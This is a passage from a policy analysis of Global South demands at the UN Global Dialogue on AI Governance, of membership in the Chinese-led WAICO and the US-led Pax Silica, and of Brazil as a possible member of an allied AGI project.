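The joint statement by the G77 and China had to satisfy well over a hundred members, so it can hide disagreements among them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out that the statement never mentions human rights. Yet Uruguay, which delivered the statement, and India both mentioned human rights in their own speeches. Members presumably left the subject out because they disagreed about it. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs nevertheless listed human rights as an area of emerging convergence, which seems to overstate the agreement.

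National speeches give a better idea of priorities:

- **India.** Its minister of state for external affairs said that the Global South could not take part meaningfully until the world closed the "glaring capacity gaps", as The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse* also reports. On this view a seat is worth little to a government without the experts to use it, much like the African Union's difficulty in staffing its place at the G20.
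- **Indonesia.** Its minister summed up the country's position as "capacity before compliance". The requests included computing and cloud access, AI in local languages, and voluntary finance. ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, adds that the minister rejected forced uniformity in national rules.
- **Brazil.** When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, Brazil had supported voluntary financing and warned against "new forms of structural dependency", according to its foreign ministry, the Ministério das Relações Exteriores. It also wanted developing countries to have a defining role in governance.
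- **Kenya.** In Geneva it helped launch a coalition on protecting children from AI risks with Spain, France and the European Union, as Dawan Africa's *Kenya joins global coalition to protect children from AI risks* (2026) reports. Kenya has been willing to work with rich countries on a narrow problem outside the G77.
- **The African Group.** Uganda endorsed the group's statement and called for computing capacity, training and finance. "We come to help write them," its minister said of international AI policies, according to Uganda's Ministry of ICT's *Uganda Champions Inclusive Global AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). The minister put Africa's share of the world's AI computing capacity at less than 1 per cent.

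Malawi's minister said that when poor countries are asked to meet the same standards as rich ones, those without reliable electricity, trained staff or money for computing must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". They would face the same choice if an AGI project required costly inspections or security measures before providing any benefits.

### Which demands need membership?

The table sorts the main demands and gives examples of who made them. The last column shows whether an allied AGI project could meet each demand without admitting the country that made it.

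| Demand | Made by, for example | Possible without membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Indonesia, Pakistan, Uganda | Yes |
| Open models | BRICS, Namibia, Pakistan | Only for weaker or older models |
| Money | G77, Brazil, Zimbabwe | Yes |
| Training | G77, India, Senegal | Yes |
| Data and language | Indonesia, Mali, Uganda | Language yes, control of data partly |
| A say in rules | Kenya, Pakistan, Uganda | Partly, through work on standards and safety tests |
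| Freedom from technology restrictions | BRICS, China | Partly, but the training limit would remain |

**Computing capacity** is the clearest case where the founders could offer more than Forethought proposes. Its plan makes the right to buy frontier chips a benefit of membership, but a modest data centre in Kampala or Jakarta would pose little threat to the project's training limit of 10²⁷ operations. With 1,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it would take about 32 years to reach that limit. The founders would still have to prevent resale and stop several small data centres from combining their work, but they could do both without giving countries such as Uganda a vote.

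**Money** should be easier still to provide. The proposed $3 billion fund would equal 0.3 per cent of the cost of a $1 trillion project. If the project were also valued at $1 trillion, the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing would be worth $100 billion on paper. But countries can't use shares that might pay a profit in the 2030s to buy computers or pay teachers now. The founders could make their offer more attractive by replacing a small part of the promised equity with early payments.

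**Training and language** programmes require more patience than money. Britain, which would be a founding member under Forethought's plan, told the Geneva meeting that it supports 13 AI labs across Africa and Asia and is helping to build tools in more than 40 African languages. It also supports a maternal health service in Kenya that has reached millions of mothers. None of these programmes required giving African governments a vote on British AI policy. But the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that access to AI without the ability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

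Demands for control over data are harder to meet. South Centre wants governments to treat national training data as "a sovereign resource" and decide how others may use it, and Mali made a similar demand in Geneva. An AGI project could pay for new collections of medical records or speech, with the consent of the people concerned, but it could not easily return data that companies had already copied from the internet and used to train their models.

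The demand for **open models** conflicts with the project's security whether or not a country joins. At their 2025 summit, the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India and Indonesia, called for open-source AI and global sharing of technology (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). An allied project that kept its weights secret could publish a weaker model, but it could not publish its best one without giving up control of how people used it. Joining as a non-founding member would not give India the weights either. Chinese developers that give away capable models can meet this demand more easily, so the allied project would need to be better in some other way.

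**Freedom from restrictions** causes a similar conflict. In their AI declaration, BRICS leaders affirmed every country's right to make its own AI rules, develop research capacity and "foster technological autonomy". The founders could relax export controls for countries that kept to the agreement. But a treaty in which nine states limited everyone else's training runs would contradict the declaration, even if the limit didn't affect most signatories for years. India might accept the limit more readily if it had helped set it and the limit applied equally to the founders.

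The last request is for **a say in rules**. South Centre argues that discussions of AI governance will be legitimate only if the Global South has "an equal voice". It asks for a part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. Pakistan's minister likewise defined inclusion as "a voice in writing the rules". An AGI project could invite outside governments to help write its safety tests, require its board to answer their objections, and publish the results. This would give them more influence than an ordinary newcomer gets under Forethought's voting rules, but it would not let them decide when to release a model. A government that wanted that power would need founding rights or a specific veto.

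### Distrust of Western-led AI

The demand for a say reflects a fear of dependence. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the 2025 BRICS summit that AI must not become "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). In Geneva, Pakistan's minister complained that other countries build and control the main models, while the risks, including job losses and "new dependencies", fall on those least able to absorb them.

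Gabon's minister also objected on cultural grounds, calling AI "largely shaped by Western culture and values" in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, another machine-made transcript. But the minister saw an opportunity for smaller models adapted to local needs. A government with that view might rather have tools it could adapt than a seat in a project building one very powerful system.

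Campaigners have used the harshest language. Two networks of civil society groups from the Global South said the development of AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", in a statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation. The charge, often called technological colonialism, is that poor countries supply data and labour, foreign companies turn them into products, and the poor countries then pay to use the results. The campaigners blamed Chinese as well as American companies. They also called for a "Global South-led AI paradigm", according to APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Giving India a seat in an American-led project would do little to satisfy that demand.

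American companies have a much larger presence online than Chinese ones. Third World Network cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main AI sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent. These figures leave out people who download a model and run it themselves, so they probably understate the reach of Chinese open models. They also don't show whether users feel exploited, since a person in Nairobi could like ChatGPT and still object to the US government deciding what it can do.

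### A seat with nothing to decide

UN membership does not guarantee influence either. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* promises every country "a seat at the table", but Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) points out that the Dialogue is not a regulatory body. The first question in the test for tokenism is whether a participant can change a decision. Uganda and the United States fare equally on that question because the Dialogue makes no binding decisions for either to change.

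Participation is also unequal in practice. In April 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel support so that developing countries could send representatives. On the second afternoon in Geneva, the chairs apologised for ending the ministerial session before everyone on the list had spoken. A year earlier, some 170 countries attended the summit of the UN's telecommunications agency, but its head said that more than 100 still lacked a meaningful voice in AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue*.

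The scientific panel has problems of representation too. It has 40 seats for 193 UN members, and its experts serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan expert would not speak for Kenya. Uganda asked the panel to draw more on research and experience from the Global South. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee over links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, while Mexico praised the panel's "solid balance" of regions and disciplines. These criticisms of its make-up are fairly mild. The panel's larger limitation is that it can only advise, however balanced its membership.

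An allied AGI project could therefore give some countries more influence than they have at the UN, even though it would have fewer members. A founding seat would give India power over real decisions. But the G77 could reasonably prefer a weak forum that includes every country to a strong one that includes only India from the group, especially if the strong one might later make rules for the countries left out.

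### What governments might give up

A government's speeches don't show how much it would sacrifice to get what it asks for. Indonesia can request cloud access, finance and respect for national rules in the same speech because nobody has made it choose among them. It hasn't had to say whether it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, stop buying Chinese equipment, or give up a vote in return for more computing capacity. Brazil's diplomats may care more about representation than its health ministry does, and the ministry might gladly accept a useful medical AI from a project that Brazil didn't help run.

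Governments made these demands at the UN, where calling for equality is customary and no one was offering a share in an AGI project. In a private negotiation, India might settle for less than an equal voice, or ask for far more than training and chips once it saw what the founders would control. Its diplomats would also have a reason to exaggerate their interest in votes if they expected to give them up for something else.

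The American delegate in Geneva came closer to making an offer, promising to share the "full AI stack", from chips to finished applications, with partner countries and inviting others to join. Governments show their priorities more clearly by accepting such offers than by applauding a speech. The same is true of joining Shanghai-based WAICO or Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains.

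## Which states joined the Chinese-led and US-led AI groupings

Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya have joined the Chinese-led WAICO, and India has joined the US-led Pax Silica. These decisions are better evidence of governments' preferences than speeches at the UN, because a government that joins one great power's grouping risks annoying the other. But they mostly don't show which offers governments turned down or never received.

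### Signing in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the country's annual AI conference in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), those who signed included Pakistan's foreign minister, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a Kazakh deputy prime minister who is also the minister for AI. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Brazil as another signatory, and BRICS Africa Channel names South Africa.

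The fullest list of WAICO members includes Kenya but not India. It appears in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China.

Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed too on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese-led grouping had 38 founding members by November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. States that joined later therefore count as founders, which Forethought's plan for an AGI project would not allow.

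SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members contain nearly half the world's population. The share is closer to 40 per cent based on current population figures, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

WAICO plans to train people, support joint research and open-source AI, and match countries that need AI with suppliers. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of mostly former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's plans. Apart from money, these plans are close to what the G77 asked for in Geneva, but WAICO has not yet had time to deliver much of them.

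### A vote equal to China's

WAICO's formal rules treat small members very well. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that its council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. Each member appears to have one vote.

If all 38 members ratify the treaty and attend, a decision needs 26 votes. Any 13 members could block it, so China could not do so alone. Kenya would have as much voting power as China, whereas it would have none over ordinary decisions in Forethought's project.

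But Chinese companies own most of the technology that the other members want, and a council majority could not make them share it. China might also gain influence by covering most of the organisation's costs, because other members may then hesitate to outvote it. A month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* listed who would pay among the questions still open.

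The treaty also takes effect after only three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved it on 6 November. China was the first member to ratify, so two more ratifications would be enough for WAICO to start work. Any two of the three members could then pass a decision, and the three would presumably write the council's detailed rules before most of the others joined.

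Brazil could easily be among the states that join late. Its Congress took 20 months to approve the agreement with CERN, and at that pace it would approve this treaty in March 2028.

### From seven signatories to an inner ten

Pax Silica covers the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, chips, energy and data centres. The US State Department coordinates it and calls the participants "trusted partners". It began on 12 December 2025 at a summit in Washington, where the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed a non-binding declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026, and India joined on 20 February, during its AI summit in New Delhi.

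By the end of June, 24 states had signed, including the Philippines, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan. Paraguay, the only country that voted with the United States against the UN's scientific panel, also joined in June. Italy became the 25th signatory in July. A separate statement on AI opportunity was signed by 35 states.

On 15 November, ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common way to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and commits them to protecting these together. According to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026), they signed it at a "Founders Retreat". The ten were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the UAE and India, the next three to join. India had drawn some criticism at home for missing the launch, but nine months after joining it was being treated as a founder.

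The list of signatories is useful evidence about which partners the US government will accept. Only five of the nine founders in Forethought's plan are among the ten signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Germany belongs to the wider grouping but did not sign in San Francisco, Canada is an observer, and New Zealand has not joined. The other five signatories are India, Israel, Singapore and two Gulf monarchies with cheap energy and money to invest. The US government therefore did not restrict this grouping to close intelligence allies or to democracies. It also accepted India as a tenth founder, which weakens the argument that a tenth founder would prevent a deal on AGI.

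But the United States gave up very little by admitting India to this group, much less than it would by granting India a kill switch. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) reports that the declaration offers India no investment, contract or guaranteed access to controlled technology.

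### In one, in both or in neither

The table gives examples, using the 37 WAICO members on SESEC's list.

| Membership | Examples |
|---|---|
| WAICO only | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, South Africa, Vietnam |
| Pax Silica only | Argentina, Chile, Germany, India, Japan, Philippines, Qatar, UAE, United States |
| Both | Kazakhstan |
| Neither | Bangladesh, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia |

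Some lists of WAICO's members add Singapore, which would make it the 38th and the second state in both groupings.

Most developing countries have joined neither grouping. Excluding China, only about 40 of the G77's more than 130 members have joined either one. Bangladesh had a US invitation in August but has not yet signed.

In Africa, 13 states have joined WAICO and none has joined Pax Silica. WAICO says that any state can join, while Pax Silica chooses its partners, so the difference may not reflect a preference for China. Kenya, for example, may have been able to join only WAICO. If so, its signature shows that it preferred WAICO to joining neither grouping, but is little evidence of how it would respond to a US offer.

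The groupings also do not divide democracies from autocracies. WAICO includes Iran, Myanmar and Belarus, but also democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. This complicates the case for an AGI project that would base its legitimacy on the consent of democracies.

BRICS has split as well. Seven of its ten members are in WAICO, India and the UAE are in Pax Silica, and Egypt is in neither. Some regional rivals have also joined different groupings. Pakistan and Brazil are in WAICO, while their respective rivals, India and Argentina, are in Pax Silica. Rivalry may not be the reason, but an AGI project built from Pax Silica's members would start with only one country from each pair.

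### Shared values or an open door

In June 2026, William Guey and four co-authors, whose study raised the question of funding, compared the planned WAICO with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. Their comparison offers one explanation for WAICO's appeal, which is that any sovereign state could join. They class the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe's AI convention as clubs whose members must share certain values, such as democracy and human rights.

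Guey and colleagues also rated the attention each of the 15 cases gives to sovereignty, development, openness, rights and safety, scoring each theme 0, 0.5 or 1. They then added the first three ratings and subtracted the last two. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act scored −2. All four bodies with a values test scored −1 or lower. They conclude that WAICO, unlike any established body, combines open entry with a focus on sovereignty and development. The only other case with this combination was a 2023 Chinese declaration on which WAICO builds.

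The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. Because it adds three ratings and subtracts two, a body that fully emphasised all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is also open to all, scored +1. The researchers also judged WAICO by a founding announcement but several of the others by negotiated legal texts. They did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores.

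Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, so they might be inclined to see WAICO favourably. But they published their data and gave WAICO the joint lowest score for organisational machinery. They also made three predictions before anyone had signed the treaty, and all three have held up reasonably well:

- Members would mostly be developing countries that Western-led bodies had left out. No G7 or EU country has joined.
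- The treaty would set no political condition for entry. According to SESEC, WAICO says that any state can join.
- Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia appear to belong to both.

None of the predictions was very risky, since China had already said who the organisation was for. They also don't show that open membership caused anyone to join. Pax Silica was not among the 15 cases and fits neither type. It has no values test that would exclude Qatar, but it isn't open to everyone either. Most of its partners have something the supply chain needs, such as minerals, factories, energy or capital.

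### Attraction, low cost or hedging

Open membership probably helped WAICO, because governments that can't pass a test of democratic values, or resent having to take one, have a reason to prefer a body that doesn't require it. But about 155 other UN members could have joined and have not. Pax Silica, which is selective, added 18 states in its first eight months, while WAICO has added nine in the four months since its first signing. Selectivity evidently doesn't deter governments that expect chips or investment in return for joining.

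CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, thinks WAICO could matter without replacing other bodies. CEIAS argues that WAICO could make Chinese approaches to AI seem normal by training officials and setting standards, and that members could then promote those approaches elsewhere. If so, WAICO could become more influential than its treaty suggests, and a government that joined for the training might come to prefer Chinese rules.

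A less flattering explanation is that governments joined because membership required so little of them. When China ratified the WAICO treaty, the other 37 members had only signed it. Signing earned them some goodwill in Beijing and did not require them to stop buying American chips. Pax Silica's declaration is also non-binding. Ratifications, payments and changes in what governments buy will be better evidence of commitment than signatures.

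Joining had drawbacks for some states, though. The Netherlands takes part in Pax Silica only as a "non-signing partner". It is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, so it has perhaps the most to lose from stricter export controls. Some Dutch officials worry about further limits on ASML's sales to China. Forethought's proposal would make the Netherlands a founder of an AGI project that controlled chip exports much more tightly.

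The Philippines, which signed Pax Silica in April, has had more trouble. It plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone for AI and electronics at New Clark City, a project that farmers' groups called a sell-out. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, denied asking for immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Protests against Pax Silica continued before a regional summit in November, and a prisoners' support group accused the police of mass arrests.

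The Philippines' membership did not settle whether Filipinos accept the arrangement, and it gave opponents something specific to attack. An AGI project that put a data centre in a member country could cause the same dispute, especially if the centre came with foreign guards or inspectors.

**Hedging** means keeping good relations with both sides in case either becomes unreliable or too demanding. Kazakhstan is the clearest example. It signed Pax Silica's declaration on 26 June and the WAICO treaty on 16 July, and it remains on both lists, so states don't have to choose between the two, at least at this level of commitment.

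But Kazakhstan is the only state in both WAICO and Pax Silica, unless Singapore is also a member of WAICO. If 37 states had joined WAICO and 25 had joined Pax Silica at random, about five would be in both. Either states have mostly chosen one side, or the United States has kept the groups separate by choosing whom to invite. Kazakhstan also has large deposits of minerals that both sides want, so they would probably be more willing to let it join both groupings than to let Kenya do so.

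It is also not among the ten that signed in San Francisco. A WAICO member can belong to the outer circle of Pax Silica, but it is uncertain whether one can belong to the inner circle. Singapore's position matters because, if Singapore belongs to WAICO, even an original signatory of Pax Silica can join the Chinese-led organisation and keep its place.

Many governments hedge between China and the United States without joining both groups. India and the UAE belong to Pax Silica but are also in BRICS with China. Vietnam has signed with WAICO but exports more to the United States than to any other country. Membership lists don't show this balancing, so they make the two groups look more like blocs than they are.

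All three explanations are probably true of some members. The best explanation for the number of signatures is that signing requires little, which is true for nearly every member. WAICO's open membership better explains why so many African states are in it, and hedging explains Kazakhstan's choice. None of these explanations gives the founders of an AGI project much reason to treat a WAICO signature as a rejection of the West.

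### Why India's decision counts for more

India could have joined either grouping, since the Chinese-led WAICO was open to it and the United States had invited it to join the American-led Pax Silica. It has joined Pax Silica, signed that grouping's second declaration, and stayed out of WAICO.

India already borrows from the China-led AIIB, so its decision to stay out of WAICO was not simply a refusal to join anything run from China. Rather than loans, WAICO offers training and standards, which India can partly provide for itself and would like to provide to others. Pakistan's presence may also have deterred India, though both countries take part in CERN. India's young chip industry also needs equipment and investment that mostly come from Pax Silica members.

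The choice also suggests how India practises non-alignment. It is willing to join American-led groups while staying in the groups it shares with China, and it seems to judge each offer by what it would gain and how much freedom it would keep. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) presents the San Francisco text as a response to competition with China, but Makhana Mornings points out that the text never names China or lists banned suppliers. India might have found a more explicit version harder to sign.

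An AGI project could therefore reasonably expect India to consider an offer, but the terms would have to differ from Pax Silica's. Pax Silica leaves India free to train any model, whereas Forethought's treaty would cap India's training runs and let other members decide whether to approve larger ones. India has shown that it will work with the United States on AI supply chains, but not that it would accept these limits.

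India is also important to Pax Silica's claim to represent more than rich countries. The 25 signatory states have about 31 per cent of the world's population, but would have only about 13 per cent without India.

### An offer nobody has made

Neither grouping gives its members a share in building frontier AI. WAICO members get no part of Chinese AI companies' model weights or profits, and no vote on when those companies train or release a model, even a dangerous one. Pax Silica members likewise get none of these from American companies. Membership may bring other benefits, such as a chip factory for India or trained engineers for Kenya.

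The two groupings also require much less of their members than an AGI project would. They do not limit the size of members' training runs or send inspectors into their data centres. Brazil signed in Shanghai without being asked to accept such obligations, so its signature doesn't show whether it would accept them in return for equity and a real vote.

The founders would have to decide early whether WAICO members could join. Banning them would exclude Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and would force a choice that most developing countries have so far avoided. Restricting what members do, such as passing on technical information, would be better than restricting which other organisations they belong to.

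## Brazil and Indonesia as prospective members

Brazil and Indonesia are the two largest democracies in WAICO. They also belong to BRICS and the G20, and they still want American investment. Whether an allied AGI project could persuade them to join depends on what each would contribute, what it wants, which ties limit it, who at home would object, and whether other countries would feel represented by that country.

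### Brazil's assets

The national AI plan that Brazil's government presented in 2024 provides about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) up to 2028 for a supercomputer, training, public services and support for companies. A seat on the board of Forethought's project would cost more than $10 billion. Brazil could find the money in its foreign reserves, but a president would struggle to explain sending abroad more than twice what the plan provides for AI at home.

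Brazil's electricity is a better asset, because nearly nine-tenths of it comes from renewable sources and a data centre used for training can be far from its users. In September 2025 a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress approves it, offered tax breaks to data centres that ran on clean power and kept a tenth of their capacity for Brazilian customers. If Brazil became a tenth founder, and the nine founders other than the United States split their half of the project's computing capacity equally, Brazil would host about 5.6 per cent of the total.

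Brazil also has the world's second-largest reserves of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. It mines very little of them, and China does most of the world's refining. The United States clearly wants access, and its 2026 tariff on Brazilian goods exempted rare earths and some other metals, according to The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026). American officials have also discussed minerals with Ronaldo Caiado, a conservative politician from the state of Goiás, which caused unease in Brazil's presidential palace, according to ISTOÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026). But a new mine and refinery can take a decade to build, so the minerals may give Brazil more bargaining power over trade than over AGI.

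Brazil has good universities but few chips. *Sumario Executivo Soberania Digital* (2026), a Brazilian technical note, lists dependence on foreign cloud services and AI systems, low spending on research, and gaps in semiconductors and high-performance computing. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told ISTOÉ that if the university received 10 million reais for AI projects, half would go on cloud storage from foreign companies such as Amazon or Huawei.

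### What Brazil means by sovereignty

Brazilian officials usually describe their aim as digital sovereignty, which the technical note defines as the ability to understand, develop and effectively regulate technology. This is a less drastic goal than making everything at home. The government says that Brazil must not depend on either a Chinese or a Western model and will talk to any initiative that helps it build its own capacity.

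Its stated reasons for joining WAICO fit that position. According to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026), the government mainly wants the services that WAICO plans to offer, and expects it to work with the UN. The foreign ministry's note, quoted in Farinelli's *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (2026), stressed safe, ethical and people-centred uses of AI. None of these reasons requires Brazil to reject an American offer. Even an article promoting WAICO from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), quotes an AI governance specialist, Ettore Arpini, who thinks Brazil could play a significant role by keeping its links with both Chinese and Western initiatives.

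The form of an allied project would be a bigger problem than its purpose. Brazil wants a multilateral system that answers to the "global majority", according to CGI.br, the committee that coordinates its internet policy. The *Declaração de Líderes* (2025), from the BRICS summit that Brazil chaired in Rio de Janeiro, calls for more representative and democratic international institutions. The leaders' separate statement on AI governance put the UN at the centre of any global rules. A treaty written by nine states that limits training runs everywhere else is almost the opposite of this.

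Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", as Simanjuntak (2026) reports. He wants countries to rely on strong partnerships with the United States instead. His disagreement with Brazil is partly about words, since a Brazilian data centre full of American chips could satisfy both governments. But they would still have to agree on whose courts had authority over it and who could switch it off.

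Brazil's AI bill would set rules on transparency, levels of risk and liability. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the lower house was still considering it in June 2026, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). If it becomes law, Brazil will probably expect the project's AI to follow it in Brazilian hospitals and banks. The founders could accept that fairly easily, because companies already adapt their products to European law. They would find it much harder to let Brazilian regulators inspect the model itself.

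### Tariffs, courts and platforms

Brazil's relations with the United States have been poor since July 2025, when President Trump raised tariffs on Brazilian goods and linked them to former president Jair Bolsonaro's trial for attempting a coup. The table is based mainly on three summaries of Brazilian foreign policy news by OPEB (2025), Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026), and Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026).

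| Date | In the United States | Brazil's response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Tariff rises from 10 to 50 per cent; sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice | Threatens reciprocal measures and calls the sanctions unacceptable interference |
| February 2026 | Courts invalidate the emergency tariffs | Talks continue |
| July 2026 | New 25 per cent tariff after a trade investigation | Keeps negotiating |
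| November 2026 | Proposal for a further 10 per cent on aircraft, and higher duties on sugar | Refuses to yield and keeps open a case at the World Trade Organization |

The United States lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December 2025, but the trade dispute continues. A public hearing on the latest proposal will take place on 14 January 2027.

The USTR (2026), the American trade representative's office, announced the 25 per cent tariff on 15 July, and Brazil signed the WAICO treaty the next day. The tariff probably made the decision to sign more popular without causing it. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and Brazil was already talking to China about cloud computing, chips and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026).

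Several American complaints concern how Brazil governs technology. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) describes findings about secret court orders requiring X, Meta and Google to remove political content. Brazil blocked X from August to October 2024 and has suspended the video site Rumble since February 2025. Another finding concerns Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, which all financial institutions with more than 500,000 accounts must offer. The United States also objects to Brazil's lower tariffs on some goods from Mexico and India.

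Brazil says the latest U.S. tariff proposal is meant to force it to change its domestic rules on Pix and digital commerce. U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the purpose was to bring Brazil "to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). The Brazilian government said that it was already at the table and that the United States had promised in August to send terms for a possible trade agreement but had not done so.

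A Brazilian government would expect Washington to use access to the project as leverage, as it has used tariffs, so that the more Brazil relied on the project's AI, the more it would have to lose by regulating an American company. The US would have a concern of its own, because members vote on constraints on the AI's values under Forethought's plan. A US administration that accuses Brazilian courts of suppressing political speech would not want Brazil to help decide what an AGI may say. Brazil has more reason to worry, because the US could outvote it on any ordinary decision.

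### A divided electorate

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won re-election on 25 October 2026 with 51.79 per cent of the vote, against 48.21 per cent for Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son. CBS News' *Brazil presidential election heads to runoff* (2026) describes Flávio Bolsonaro as an ally of President Trump. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, after a late extension of voting hours and chaos at some polling places.

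Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reports that Lula said in his victory speech that Brazil had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms and was nobody's backyard. He also promised stronger digital regulation. Having just campaigned on resisting American pressure, he could hardly join an American-led project on ordinary terms a few months later.

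But the new Congress is conservative, and treaties need its approval. It might well be friendlier to an American project than Lula is, and less keen to ratify WAICO. Opposition to an allied project would come more from the left, from researchers who want public computing capacity, and from nationalists. *Soberania Cognitiva* (Coutinho 2026), an opinion article on a Brazilian defence site, objects that Brazil is giving up billions of reais in tax so that foreign companies can use its land and energy to build other nations' "cognitive power". It also notes that Anthropic limited early access to a powerful model to 12 American companies.

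New data centres would also face local objections. Federal prosecutors held a seminar in August 2026 on how AI infrastructure and mineral mining affect water supplies and traditional communities, according to the programme of MPF's *Infraestrutura de Inteligência Artificial, Mineração de Minerais Críticos e Uso da Água* (2026). The same month, a Senado Federal (2026) committee held a hearing on a bill to regulate AI data centres. A project that promised Brazil jobs and computing capacity would still have to persuade the people living next to the data centres, as the United States has found in the Philippines.

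The close result also means that Brazil's policy could change. Lula is wary of Washington, but the next president could be friendly to it, and will take office in January 2031, perhaps in the middle of an AGI project. The founders should therefore avoid a deal that depends on one leader. Brazil should do the same, since American policy towards it could change after the US presidential election of 2028.

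### An offer to Brazil

Nobody has offered Brazil a place in an AGI project, so its response can only be inferred. It would be most likely to accept an offer that included only benefits and required little formal commitment: chips for data centres under Brazilian law, computing time for universities, models it could adapt, and a part in writing safety tests. It could be years before the training limit constrained Brazil, so it might voluntarily promise to respect the limit even if it refused to sign a treaty that imposed one.

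Brazil would be harder to persuade to accept associate status in an AGI project than at CERN, where the stakes were low and the council had no power over Brazilian companies. Associate members of the AGI project would have binding obligations but no vote, and the project would be led by the United States, which has imposed tariffs on Brazil's exports. Lula might accept the political trouble of joining in return for a founding seat, which would give Brazil a veto-like role in major decisions and suit its long campaign for a permanent place on the UN Security Council. But the United States would be very unlikely to offer Brazil a founding seat during the present dispute.

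Brazil's strongest reason to accept only benefits is that membership could give the United States another way to pressure Brazil over its domestic laws. The founders could weaken this objection by agreeing that no member may withdraw access because of a trade dispute or another country's rules on platforms. Brazil might not believe that promise, and it would have more trust in equipment already in its own data centres.

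Brazil has refused to change its policies despite a 50 per cent tariff. Its agreement would therefore be hard to get, but other countries would probably take it seriously, since few would assume that Brazil had signed only to avoid the consequences of staying out. Brazil would still not represent Latin America, because Argentina and Mexico reject that role for it. Some in the G77 might also feel abandoned if Brazil moved from defending the UN to helping run an exclusive group.

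### Indonesia's minerals and ambitions

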